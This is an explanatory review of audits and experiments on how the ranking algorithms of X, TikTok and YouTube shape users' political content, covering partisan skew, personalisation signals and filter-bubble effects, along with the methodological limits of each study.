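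In February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts those users followed. The users answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them. On average, they rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones. Among political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower.

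The ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards political opponents, by 0.24. The hostility measure counts attacks by either side, including attacks on the reader's own. Left-leaning and right-leaning users both saw this extra hostility, and reading the ranked tweets made both groups feel worse about the other side.

Milli and colleagues tested ranking posts by what people say they want, selecting the ten tweets that each user had rated highest out of the roughly 20 in the study. The new feeds were less angry, partisan and hostile than X's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

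So a ranking based on stated preferences could be closer to a filter bubble than the engagement ranking it replaced, because it would narrow political content towards the user's own party. A partial remedy was to break ties between tweets the user rated equally by choosing the ones without hostility, instead of choosing at random. This made the feed much less hostile without adding more tweets from the user's own side. However, the pool of tweets was small, and X's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. People might welcome polite posts from political opponents if the pool contained more of them.

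Other researchers have let users adjust the ranking. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set weights on Schwartz's values, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. Epstein acknowledged to 404 Media that feeds like these could turn into echo chambers of shared values.

### Switching the ranking on and off

None of these comparisons shows whether ranking changes people over time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to either the For You feed or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the For You feed and 24% the chronological one.

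This gave the researchers two experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. They did the reverse with people who started on the ranked feed. The effects are in percentage points:

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
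| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

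Switching the ranked feed on made people more conservative, but switching it off didn't make them less so. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative political activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological one. People who had used the ranked feed for years had probably followed such accounts long before the experiment, and they didn't unfollow them when the ranking was switched off, so they kept seeing their posts.

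This could also explain why an earlier experiment, which only switched the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, found no effect on political attitudes.

The explanation combines results from different people, because nobody in the experiment went from the chronological feed to the ranked one and back. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to be white and to have a degree. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry. But Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that people who change the default setting also react differently to what they see.

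The result also complicates every study that uses the chronological feed as its baseline. If X's ranking led a user to follow a conservative activist last year, that activist's posts now count as the user's own choice, so comparing the two feeds today misses part of ranking's effect. Milli and colleagues mention this limitation in their study, and it applies equally to the finding that people's followed accounts match their values.

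The experiment randomised users' feeds but not their politics, so it can't establish that X responds to party. But a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants, which provides some evidence. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked feeds. For Republicans and Independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. Ranking raised the conservative share for both groups, as it would if X favoured conservative posts for everyone.

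Among posts by political activists, by contrast, ranking promoted those from the user's own side more strongly in both groups, so X must have been responding to something that differs between the groups. The obvious candidates are whom people follow and what they like. X's ranking seems to combine a general tilt towards conservative posts with personalisation along party lines, and a study that measured only one kind of post could easily have missed one of these effects.

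The changes in attitudes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents, although Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, similar changes to two people's feeds can affect them very differently. A difference in outcomes between the parties would then be weak evidence that the system ranked their feeds differently.

### What the published code can settle

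X has released ranking code several times since March 2023, and the published weights show what X rewarded at the time of each release. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* reports that X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 in August 2026. A like still counted 0.5, as the title of a blog post on the release, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, suggests. With these weights, the agreeable post in the earlier example scores 0.060 and the infuriating one 0.055, so the agreeable post now ranks first. The lower weight makes the loop harder to start but doesn't remove it, because if the Democrat's predicted chance of replying rises to 2%, the infuriating post scores 0.105 and ranks first again.

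Researchers disagree about what a reply indicates. Epstein and colleagues say it is often a sign of confrontation. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* instead treats replies as thoughtful, since they take more effort than likes. In its data from the 2024 election, replies made up 33% of the engagement with tweets that linked to unreliable sources and 46% for reliable ones. In its simulation of X's 2023 ranking, changing the weights did little to reduce the spread of unreliable tweets. Holding back posts unless the model predicted enough replies or quotes worked better, but that rule could favour posts that make people angry enough to reply. Both views may be right, because replies can be a sign that a source is reliable even if they are a poor guide to what the people replying want to see.

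Weights also go out of date. X had already updated its 2023 list once when the Knight First Amendment Institute published an early analysis, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The 2025 code contains 30 weights, all with a default of 0.0, which would give every post the same score. According to Bekavac and Mayer, X sets the real values while the system is running, and these values can differ between groups of users in an experiment. When the software requests them, it also sends whether the viewer pays for a Premium subscription. Two people could therefore get different weights as well as different predictions, but the release doesn't show whether they do.

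Some of the code X has published no longer runs in the live feed. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that this boost has no effect in the 2025 version, although parts of the old ranking system remain in the files. Anyone who reads the code without tracing which parts the live feed uses could report rules that X has abandoned.

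Bekavac and Mayer also found code, off by default, that can count how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts X served to each user ID. If X has switched it on, the company has a record of the political mix in every feed. Outside researchers have to reconstruct that mix with browser extensions.

The code shows more about which inputs the model receives than about how it uses them. X states that the 2026 version has no hand-designed features and learns what is relevant from each user's record of likes, replies and other actions. Any effect of party on the ranking would therefore come mainly through behaviour, but the code doesn't show whether the model learned to use behaviour as a proxy for party.

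Answering that requires access to the trained model. A researcher could take a Democrat's history, delete her replies to posts she disagreed with, and have the model rank the same candidate posts again. If the infuriating posts ranked lower, her replies had been raising them. The researcher could then add the same replies to a Republican's history to see whether they affect the ranking in the same way.

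X included a small trained model in its May 2026 release, so researchers can already try this on that model. It has only two layers, so it may have learned much cruder patterns than the model behind the live feed, and the results might not carry over. Researchers couldn't learn how the loop develops over months from either model alone. They would also need the training data, to see which posts X showed people, which ones people replied to, and how the model's predictions changed each time X retrained it.

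## TikTok: accounts that differ in what they watch

Researchers outside TikTok can't edit a real Democrat's viewing history, so they create new accounts and build histories for them. They have some accounts watch Democratic videos and others Republican ones, then compare what the For You feed shows each group. This method, called behavioural seeding, varies what the accounts watch, whereas the matched accounts on X kept behaviour fixed and changed a signal.

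A seeded account's party is defined only by its watch history, so if the feeds differ, TikTok has responded to viewing behaviour associated with party. It may or may not have inferred the party itself. TikTok suits this design because its ranking software picks almost everything in the For You feed, whereas an X feed also depends heavily on whom the user follows.

### A week as a Democrat or a Republican

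The largest audit of this kind covered the 2024 US election campaign. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) set up 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks, each on its own phone with a faked location in New York, Texas or Georgia. All the accounts declared an age between 22 and 24. A Democratic or Republican account then went through three steps:

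1. It watched up to 400 recent videos from eight channels that supported one party, for a minute each.
2. It stayed off TikTok for 24 hours.
3. For six days it opened the For You feed once an hour and watched ten videos, each for up to ten seconds.

Each week, three neutral accounts in Georgia went straight to the third step. The researchers paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes, so that neither side's accounts trained on much more popular material. They kept 323 of the 567 attempted runs. The others failed for reasons such as lost internet connections and suspended accounts.

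In the third step, every account treated every video alike. A Democratic account spent as long on a video attacking Kamala Harris as a Republican account did. Differences between the feeds must therefore come from the first day's viewing or from chance.

The accounts received 284,093 recommendations, about 26% of which had a transcript. Ibrahim and colleagues used a vote among three language models to classify, from the transcripts, whether each video was political and whether it supported or attacked a party. They call a video co-partisan if it supports the account's side or attacks the other, and cross-partisan if it does the reverse. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more co-partisan content than Democratic accounts, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more cross-partisan content than Republican ones.

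Both figures seem to be percentage points. Here is a pair of feeds that would produce them, with invented levels:

| Political videos shown to | Own side | Other side | Neutral | Republican share minus Democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican accounts | 70% | 10% | 20% | +0.60 |
| Democratic accounts | 58.5% | 17.5% | 24% | −0.41 |

If the feed treated the two sides symmetrically, the scores in the last column would add up to zero. They add up to +0.19, close to the skew of about 0.2 that Ibrahim and colleagues report. The difference between the scores, 1.01, measures how strongly the feed responds to what an account has watched. The headline figures therefore describe a skew separate from personalisation, and a feed could have either one without the other.

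Most of the extra cross-partisan content attacked the party the account favored. In this analysis, anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw. Videos praising the other party were rare for both (2.9% and 2.3%). The cross-partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts were concentrated in a few subjects, including immigration and crime.

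### Popularity, supply and seeding

Perhaps Republican videos were more popular. TikTok users do engage more with toxic and partisan videos, as Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025) found in a sample of 51,680 political videos in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by simulating feeds that respond only to popularity. For each week, they drew random samples from the videos their accounts had seen so far, with each video's chance of selection depending on, for example, its likes. They repeated this with plays, comments, shares, follower counts and various combinations, and some versions also favoured newer videos. None of the 39 models described in the methods produced as large a Republican skew as the real feeds, and many produced a Democratic one. On the combined measure that most favoured Republican videos, their lead would need to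 be 9.4 times as large to explain the skew.

That is good evidence against overall popularity as the whole explanation. But the simulated feeds give each video one score for everybody, whereas a real engagement-trained feed predicts how a particular kind of user will react. Suppose left-leaning people watch attacks on their own party to the end, and right-leaning people swipe away from attacks on theirs. TikTok would then learn to show people with left-leaning histories more attacks on their own party, even if videos from both sides had the same total likes and plays. The researchers found no statistically significant difference of this kind in who comments on which videos, but they couldn't check watch time, which TikTok doesn't publish.

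A difference in the supply of videos is harder to rule out as an explanation. If 60% of partisan videos on TikTok leaned Republican, and the feed made videos from an account's own side four times as likely to appear, whichever side that was, Republican accounts would get 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.4) = 86% co-partisan videos and Democratic accounts 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.6) = 73%. That is a gap of 13 points, even though the same rule applies to every account. The popularity models partly address this, since a large surplus of Republican videos should have shown up in them too. However, they draw only on videos that TikTok had already recommended to the accounts, and a few viral videos can dominate a sample weighted by likes.

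The seed channels also differed between the parties, with eight of the twelve Democratic channels belonging to officeholders and the Republican ones more often belonging to independent creators. A senator's channel may attract journalists and opponents as well as supporters, so watching it would be a weaker sign of being a Democrat. Democratic accounts would then drift back toward the general mix sooner and see fewer co-partisan videos and more cross-partisan ones, as happened here. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that TikTok may have picked up on such differences. Adding more accounts wouldn't solve this, because they would all train on the same dozen channels per side.

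The researchers' statements about the cause vary in strength, and the experiment supports only the more cautious ones. PsyPost quotes co-author Yasir Zaki as saying that TikTok's recommendations "treat Democrats and Republicans differently, consistently, across states". The paper is more cautious, saying that the data aren't enough to determine whether ranking rules, the supply of content or something else produced the skew. The team's blog post, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, adds that the results don't show that TikTok tilted the feed on purpose.

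### Did the tilt last?

If TikTok's ranking had a built-in preference for Republican content, later audits should find it too. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) trained 20 accounts in April 2025 by searching for partisan channels and watching their videos. Before its main experiment, the study checked the accounts' For You feeds and dropped accounts whose feeds didn't match their training. The nine remaining left-leaning accounts got 45% left-leaning videos and 5% right-leaning ones, while the eight remaining right-leaning accounts got 41% right-leaning videos and 6% left-leaning ones. The feeds responded strongly to viewing history, with only a slight tilt to the left. However, dropping the mismatched accounts could have hidden an asymmetry.

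*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna et al., 2026) followed 68 accounts for up to 16 days. A language model checked each video's description and transcript against the account's assigned interest. If they matched, the account watched, liked and bookmarked the video. If not, it moved on after a second or two. In September 2025, four accounts trained on right-wing politics and four trained on left-wing politics received similar numbers of videos from their own side, and only occasional ones from the other.

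Four more accounts, run in January 2026, liked political videos from both sides. About 85% of the partisan videos in their feeds were left-wing at the start, and the share rose to about 90% over nine days. Part of the rise may come from a feedback loop, because an account that mostly sees left-wing videos mostly likes left-wing videos. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US at the time may have made left-wing videos more popular.

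The audits found a Republican tilt before the 2024 election and a left-wing tilt fourteen months later. A change in what people posted and watched would explain both. TikTok could also have changed its ranking in between, and the audits trained accounts in different ways. The comparison therefore makes a permanent preference for Republicans unlikely, but it can't rule out that the ranking favoured them in 2024.

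### The same training, different topics

Pecher and colleagues also trained accounts on climate change, vaccines and the flat-earth theory, with half the accounts on each side of the question. All the accounts in this part of the study also liked cooking videos whenever they came across one, which gave TikTok a harmless alternative to recommend. With eight accounts per topic, the totals over 15 days were:

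| Topic the accounts trained on | Videos on that topic in their feeds |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Political videos soon made up 60–80% of the feeds of accounts trained on politics. Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds of accounts trained on the other three topics. In accounts trained on both cooking and a polarising topic from the start, cooking dominated for every topic, including politics, even after a second round of training on the polarising topic alone.

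Supply may explain some of this, since TikTok has many recipe videos. But Pecher and colleagues found that popular vaccine hashtags had about as many uses as popular political ones, and TikTok still treated the two topics very differently. It may be recommending topics less when misinformation about them is common. How an account's feed responds to seeding therefore depends on the topic, and a null result for climate change doesn't mean that TikTok failed to detect the interest.

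### How much do identical accounts differ?

These comparisons mean little unless we know how far two identical accounts would diverge. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, measured this in the summer of 2021. They ran pairs of accounts side by side on the same computer, about 20 times per experiment. In most experiments, one account took an action, such as liking posts, while the other only scrolled. In 11 control experiments, both only scrolled.

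To compare two feeds, the researchers divided the number of posts that both accounts saw by the number that at least one saw. If each account sees 90 posts and 42 are the same, they see 138 distinct posts in total, so the overlap is 42 / 138 = 30% and the difference is 70%. In the control experiments, 66–70% of posts differed between accounts that the researchers had made as similar as they could. A 70% difference between one liking account and one scrolling account would therefore not be evidence that liking affects the feed.

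Subtracting the control value leaves an estimate of what the action contributed. If an account that follows creators differs from its twin in 80% of posts, following accounts for roughly ten points. Boeker and Urman also applied this to trends, since feeds should keep moving apart as TikTok learns. Their averages, in percentage points of additional difference per run, were:

| Active account's behaviour | Runs of about 90 posts | After subtracting controls | All runs | After subtracting controls |
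|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.42 | – | 0.59 | – |
| Follows a creator | 2.03 | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.00 |
| Likes posts | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Watches some posts longer | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Subtraction removes only the average noise. Any single pair may differ by much more or less than that, so researchers also need to know how widely identical pairs vary, which a permutation test takes into account. Boeker and Urman had only a handful of pairs for each action and report no such test for these trends.

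### Follows, likes and watch time

Following a creator had by far the largest effect, even though the active accounts followed only one new creator every other run. The effects of likes and watch time were too close to rank. Which one comes second depends on which runs are counted, and Boeker and Urman put likes ahead in their abstract but watch time ahead in their conclusion.

Location affected the feeds more than language did. Two accounts in the US had more posts in common than an account in the US and one in Canada, though all were using TikTok in English. Among accounts in the US, changing the language setting to German or Spanish made little consistent difference, but the accounts set to French had feeds that were more similar to each other.

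Three and a half years later, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated much of the study and got a different order. Watching some videos for longer was now the only action that made an account's feed less like its twin's. Similarity between the two feeds fell by about 2 percentage points when the account picked the videos at random and by 1.4 when it picked them by hashtag. Similarity rose by 9 points after random liking. Identical accounts had an average similarity of 10%, against 35% in the earlier study. Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues compared the hashtags on videos, while the earlier study counted shared posts, so the change in measure may explain part of the drop.

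The new order may also result more from how the test was run than from how TikTok works. When Mosnar and colleagues used European data-protection law to request the accounts' data, the watch histories were nearly complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts had the same problem on TikTok's website, while actions in the mobile app appeared in the data as expected. If TikTok never recorded a follow, the experiment couldn't measure its effect. Most earlier audits also used the website, as *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) points out. The effects of watching are also small compared with the noise, since similarity between control accounts ranged from 2% to 28%.

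Just watching videos doesn't always change an account's feed either. In a pilot, Yan and Wu had accounts passively watch many partisan videos, but the feeds showed no meaningful political personalisation. The feeds changed only after the accounts searched for channels such as Fox News by name and watched their videos. A search is a clearer sign of interest than a video left running. Ibrahim and colleagues did get a response from watching alone, but their accounts used the mobile app and watched up to 400 videos in a day, all from a few channels.

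The evidence supports saying that TikTok responds to all of these actions, but not ranking them dependably. Boeker and Urman note that people can undo a like or a follow but can't unwatch a video. Someone who lingers on distressing videos may therefore get more of them without having asked. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the European Commission made this part of a preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026. The Commission objected that the more users interact with videos about subjects such as sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends.

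### The order of comments

Yan and Wu mainly wanted to know whether TikTok also personalises the comments under a video. They used their 17 trained accounts and five untrained ones to open the same 65 election videos, then compared the top ten comments shown to each account. The videos all came from politically neutral channels and had plenty of comments from both sides.

The accounts saw almost the same comments. On average, less than 8% of the comments differed between two accounts, and the difference was no larger between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts than within each group. The order did differ on some videos. To separate this from noise, Yan and Wu used a statistic called ANOSIM, which ranks all pairs of accounts from most to least similar and compares pairs from different groups with pairs from the same group:

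R = (mean rank of between-group pairs − mean rank of within-group pairs) / (N(N − 1)/4)

where N is the number of accounts. With two left-leaning and two right-leaning accounts there are six pairs. If the two same-group pairs rank 1st and 4th, their mean is 2.5. The other four pairs rank 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 6th, with a mean of 4. So R = (4 − 2.5) / 3 = 0.5. A value of 1 means that every same-group pair is more alike than any mixed pair, and a value near 0 means that group membership makes no difference. Here the noise between identical accounts is part of the calculation, so there is nothing to subtract afterwards.

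R was close to zero for most videos but above 0.25 for more than a quarter. Yan and Wu picked out a cluster of 14 videos with strong reordering. High R values are expected there because they used R to form the cluster, but all 14 videos also had p-values below 0.01, which chance would produce for only about one video in a hundred.

Whether people see comments they agree with is much less clear. Only five of the 14 videos had enough comments from both sides to check. On some of these, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top, while the results for left-leaning comments went in both directions. Yan and Wu ran 100 tests (ten positions on each of five videos, for two kinds of comment), so about five would come out significant by chance. They describe this part as exploratory.

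### Advertisements and the price of a phone

Advertisers on TikTok can target people by the price of their phone, which gives the platform a possible proxy for income. In *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested whether phone price affects the advertisements people see. They ran 56 accounts in March and April 2026, and TikTok showed them about 80,000 videos, 30% of which were advertisements. They created two copies of every account to see how much the results varied by chance.

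The first experiment compared ways of interacting, with a group of eight accounts for each. All the accounts scrolled through the feed, and three of the groups also liked, commented on or shared roughly one in ten videos.

| Interaction | Share of advertisements |
|---|---|
| Scrolling only | 25.7% |
| Commenting | 25.9% |
| Liking | 30.8% |
| Sharing | 35.2% |

Liking and sharing had statistically significant effects, but commenting had no detectable effect. The comments consisted only of random emojis, so TikTok may have treated them as spam. The accounts liked and shared advertisements along with everything else, and those that interacted with more advertisements got more of them. Liking a video that isn't an advertisement, such as a friend's holiday video, might not have the same effect.

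In the second experiment, 24 accounts used the same mixture of likes, comments and shares, but on phones that cost $80, $499 or $924. Advertisements made up 33.9% of the videos on the cheapest phone, 31.5% on the middle one and 29.1% on the most expensive, but the effect of price was not significant (p = 0.11). Even duplicate accounts can differ by more than the cheapest and most expensive phones did. In the first experiment, two accounts named Jacob, with the same age, phone and behaviour, had 26.0% and 20.2% advertisements.

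These accounts also differed in declared age and in whether they used a man's or a woman's name. Those that declared an age of 26 saw more advertisements than those that declared 46 (34.5% against 28.4%, p = 0.03). The gender of the name made no significant difference, and TikTok may not infer gender from names at all.

Discounts differed more between phones than the number of advertisements did. Among advertisements that gave a percentage, the median discount was 45% on the cheapest phone and 20% on the most expensive. Sabri and colleagues don't report a significance test for this, and a bigger discount doesn't necessarily mean a lower price. They also used only one model at each price. The cheapest was an old Google Pixel and the most expensive was a new Samsung Galaxy, so advertisers could have been responding to the phone's brand or age rather than its price.

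## YouTube: do recommendations narrow what a user sees?

The TikTok audits showed that the feed follows what an account has watched, but they couldn't show whether a real Republican would have watched the same videos anyway. A feed is a filter bubble only if the ranking itself helps narrow what the user sees. Much of the research on this question is about YouTube. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned that YouTube might be one of the century's most powerful means of radicalising people.

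### Bots that start as copies of a real user

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of YouTube's ranking from that of users' own choices. They selected 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from the desktop browsing records of a representative US panel. Heavy viewers of far-right news account for only about 1% of histories, so a random sample would have contained almost none. They therefore took 93 histories from this group and 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news.

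For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same record of all four. For the next 60 videos, they followed different rules:

- The control bot went on replaying what the person had really watched.
- The "up next" bot always chose the first video in the sidebar, the list beside the video that is playing.
- The third bot chose at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
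- The fourth bot chose at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

Every video received its channel's score on a left–right scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Far-right videos were those more than two standard deviations to the right of the average. The researchers then calculated

preference = control bot's average score − recommendation-following bot's average score

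For a right-wing user, a positive value means that the person watched more partisan videos than a copy who clicked only on recommendations.

The value was positive for all three kinds of recommendation. In a regression that took earlier viewing into account, the baseline gap was 0.016 for the random sidebar bot, 0.029 for the "up next" bot and 0.047 for the homepage bot, or between a fifth and three fifths of a standard deviation. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003, so the gap was widest for the heaviest partisan viewers. For centrist viewers, the four bots hardly differed. The gap stayed the same over the 60 videos, so the bots did not catch up with the people they had copied. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

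Earlier research had found that people who watch several far-right videos in a row go on to watch more of them. This was probably because their interests had changed, rather than because YouTube overreacted to the burst by recommending more of the same. When a history contained such a burst just before the bots split up, the gap between the real user and the bots was generally wider than usual, because the person went on to more partisan videos and the bots did not.

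### What the gap leaves open

Hosseinmardi and colleagues say the ideal comparison is between a user who clicks only on recommendations and an otherwise identical user who ignores them all. Their control bot only approximates the second user, because it replays what someone watched on the ordinary YouTube site, where recommendations appear beside every video. That person probably found some of the videos through recommendations.

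Suppose five of the 15 videos on a far-right viewer's homepage are far-right, and he clicks one of them every time. The random homepage bot would choose a far-right video a third of the time, so its viewing would be much less partisan than his. The experiment would show that recommendations have a moderating effect, even though YouTube had recommended every far-right video he watched. The gap therefore shows that partisan users choose more partisan videos than they would by following recommendations alone, but not how they found those videos.

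Other evidence suggests that many people who watch radical videos on YouTube would have found similar videos anyway. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies of real browsing records in which these viewers also tended to visit similar material elsewhere. Their consumption of radical videos didn't rise over time or during long sessions.

The bots also copied only what people did on YouTube. Google can track visits to other websites that use its services, and a real far-right viewer may read far-right news sites. If YouTube uses that information, the bots got less personalised recommendations than the people they copied, and the experiment may have overstated how moderate those people's recommendations were.

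*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) tests whether tracking on other websites affects YouTube's recommendations, using browsers that load 20 news articles a day for five days and then open YouTube. In preliminary results from 100 browsers, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims when the browser allowed tracking, but not when it blocked tracking. The increase was 0.0134 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. A video that debunks a claim also resembles it, so this is only weak evidence that reading news elsewhere leads to more misinformation on YouTube.

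### Audits that found congenial recommendations

Other researchers have found that YouTube does give partisan users partisan recommendations. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 test accounts. Each watched 100 videos from one of five categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds per video. The researchers estimated a video's slant from the people who shared it on Twitter, by counting how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures those people followed:

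slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

The accounts' homepages matched their training:

| Account trained on | First video from the same category | First eight videos from the same category | First eight videos from the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very-left videos | 58.0% | 33.6% | 57.2% |
| Very-right videos | 65.5% | 48.0% | 68.7% |

Each account then followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. For accounts trained on very-right videos, the share of very-right videos peaked at the first step, when it was 70% higher than at the start, and was still 37% higher at the end. There was no lasting increase for accounts trained on very-left videos.

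The average slant of the very-right videos rose from 0.77 to 0.79, which Haroon and colleagues describe as a small increase in extremity. But this average seems to include only videos already in the very-right category, which starts at 0.6, so it had little room to rise. Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. About 36% of the accounts received at least one.

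*Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2022) used a similar method to study misinformation. In March 2021, its test accounts watched 40 videos that promoted misinformation and then 40 that debunked it. The study compared each account's recommendations before and after each stage, so each account served as its own baseline. Misleading recommendations increased for some topics, and watching the debunking videos could reverse the increase.

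These audits measure whether the ranking responds to what a user has watched, and therefore to any political leaning that history reveals, but not whether recommendations add to what the user would have watched anyway. Suppose a far-right viewer's next 60 videos have an average score of 0.20. A bot that copies his history and then follows recommendations averages 0.10, while a bot that does the same with a centrist's history averages 0.01. The difference between the bots shows that the ranking responds to history, even though the first bot's average is lower than that of the videos the viewer actually watched.

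| Compare the far-right bot's 0.10 with | Difference | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The centrist bot, 0.01 | +0.09 | Does the ranking respond to the user's leaning? |
| What the far-right viewer watched, 0.20 | −0.10 | Would he watch less partisan videos if he only followed recommendations? |
| What he would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations | Unknown | Have recommendations made his viewing more partisan? |

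Haroon and colleagues answered the first question and Hosseinmardi and colleagues the second, so their results don't conflict. The second study also supports a "yes" to the first question, because bots that kept watching far-right videos kept getting partisan recommendations. Neither study directly answers the third question, which is closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether YouTube radicalises its users.

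The studies also differ in how realistic their watch histories are. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that test accounts like those of Haroon and colleagues watch far more extreme content than any real user. They also found that YouTube's recommendations respond differently to a watch history when nobody is logged in, so all their bots had accounts. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts always clicked the next recommendation and that the study had no data on what real users click.

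Some older audits used accounts with no viewing history. One, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, studied recommendations among 800 political channels and found that they favoured mainstream and neutral channels over radical ones, as summarised in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024). This shows which channels YouTube favours in general, but not whether a user with a far-right history gets different recommendations.

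Researchers also disagree about whether YouTube favours one political side for all users. When Haroon and colleagues trained accounts on equal amounts of very-left and very-right videos, the accounts' homepages leaned heavily right. But Chouaki and colleagues mention another audit from the same year, which found that recommendations to users without a history leaned left.

### How quickly a preference fades

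A filter bubble is less worrying if people can easily leave it. To measure how easily they can, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used "forgetting time", the number of videos a user must watch after changing interests before the recommendations look like those of a moderate user with no far-right history. Their bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history.

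Partisan recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched about 30 centrist videos. The homepage started out less partisan but changed more slowly. Its recommendations also became roughly neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90. When the bots had first watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the sidebar changed just as quickly, but the homepage took longer.

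The sidebar may change quickly because it depends heavily on the video that is playing. Switching to centrist videos would then change it whatever YouTube has recorded about the user. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had test accounts watch 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right or the political left. The topic's share of the homepage rose, but never above half, while the recommendations beside videos hardly changed. The sidebar still seems to depend partly on the user's history, since partisan videos took about 30 steps to disappear from it completely.

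Watching thirty videos could take an evening or several weeks, and the user has to choose different videos throughout. Clicking "Not interested" on unwanted recommendations is faster. In tests by Liu, Wu and Resnick, this removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average. However, 44% of the 300 YouTube users they surveyed didn't know the button existed.

### Earlier versions of YouTube

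YouTube changed its recommendations substantially in 2019 and says this cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. Tufekci's warning describes the earlier system, and the audit by Ledwich and Zaitsev dates from the year of the change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023 and say their findings apply only to the system after 2019. Recommendations may have been more radicalising before then, but nobody can rerun the experiment on the old system.

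The later studies are also ageing. The misinformation audit dates from 2021, and Haroon and colleagues had collected their data by August 2022, as had Liu, Wu and Resnick. Some of this work is now harder to repeat because, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, YouTube no longer offers the data access that made many of the earlier audits possible. Even the fairly reassuring results from 2023 may not describe what the site recommends in late 2026.

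### Opinions after an artificial filter bubble

Recommendations could narrow what people watch without changing what they think. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people on a website that looked like YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations. They could watch up to five videos in all.

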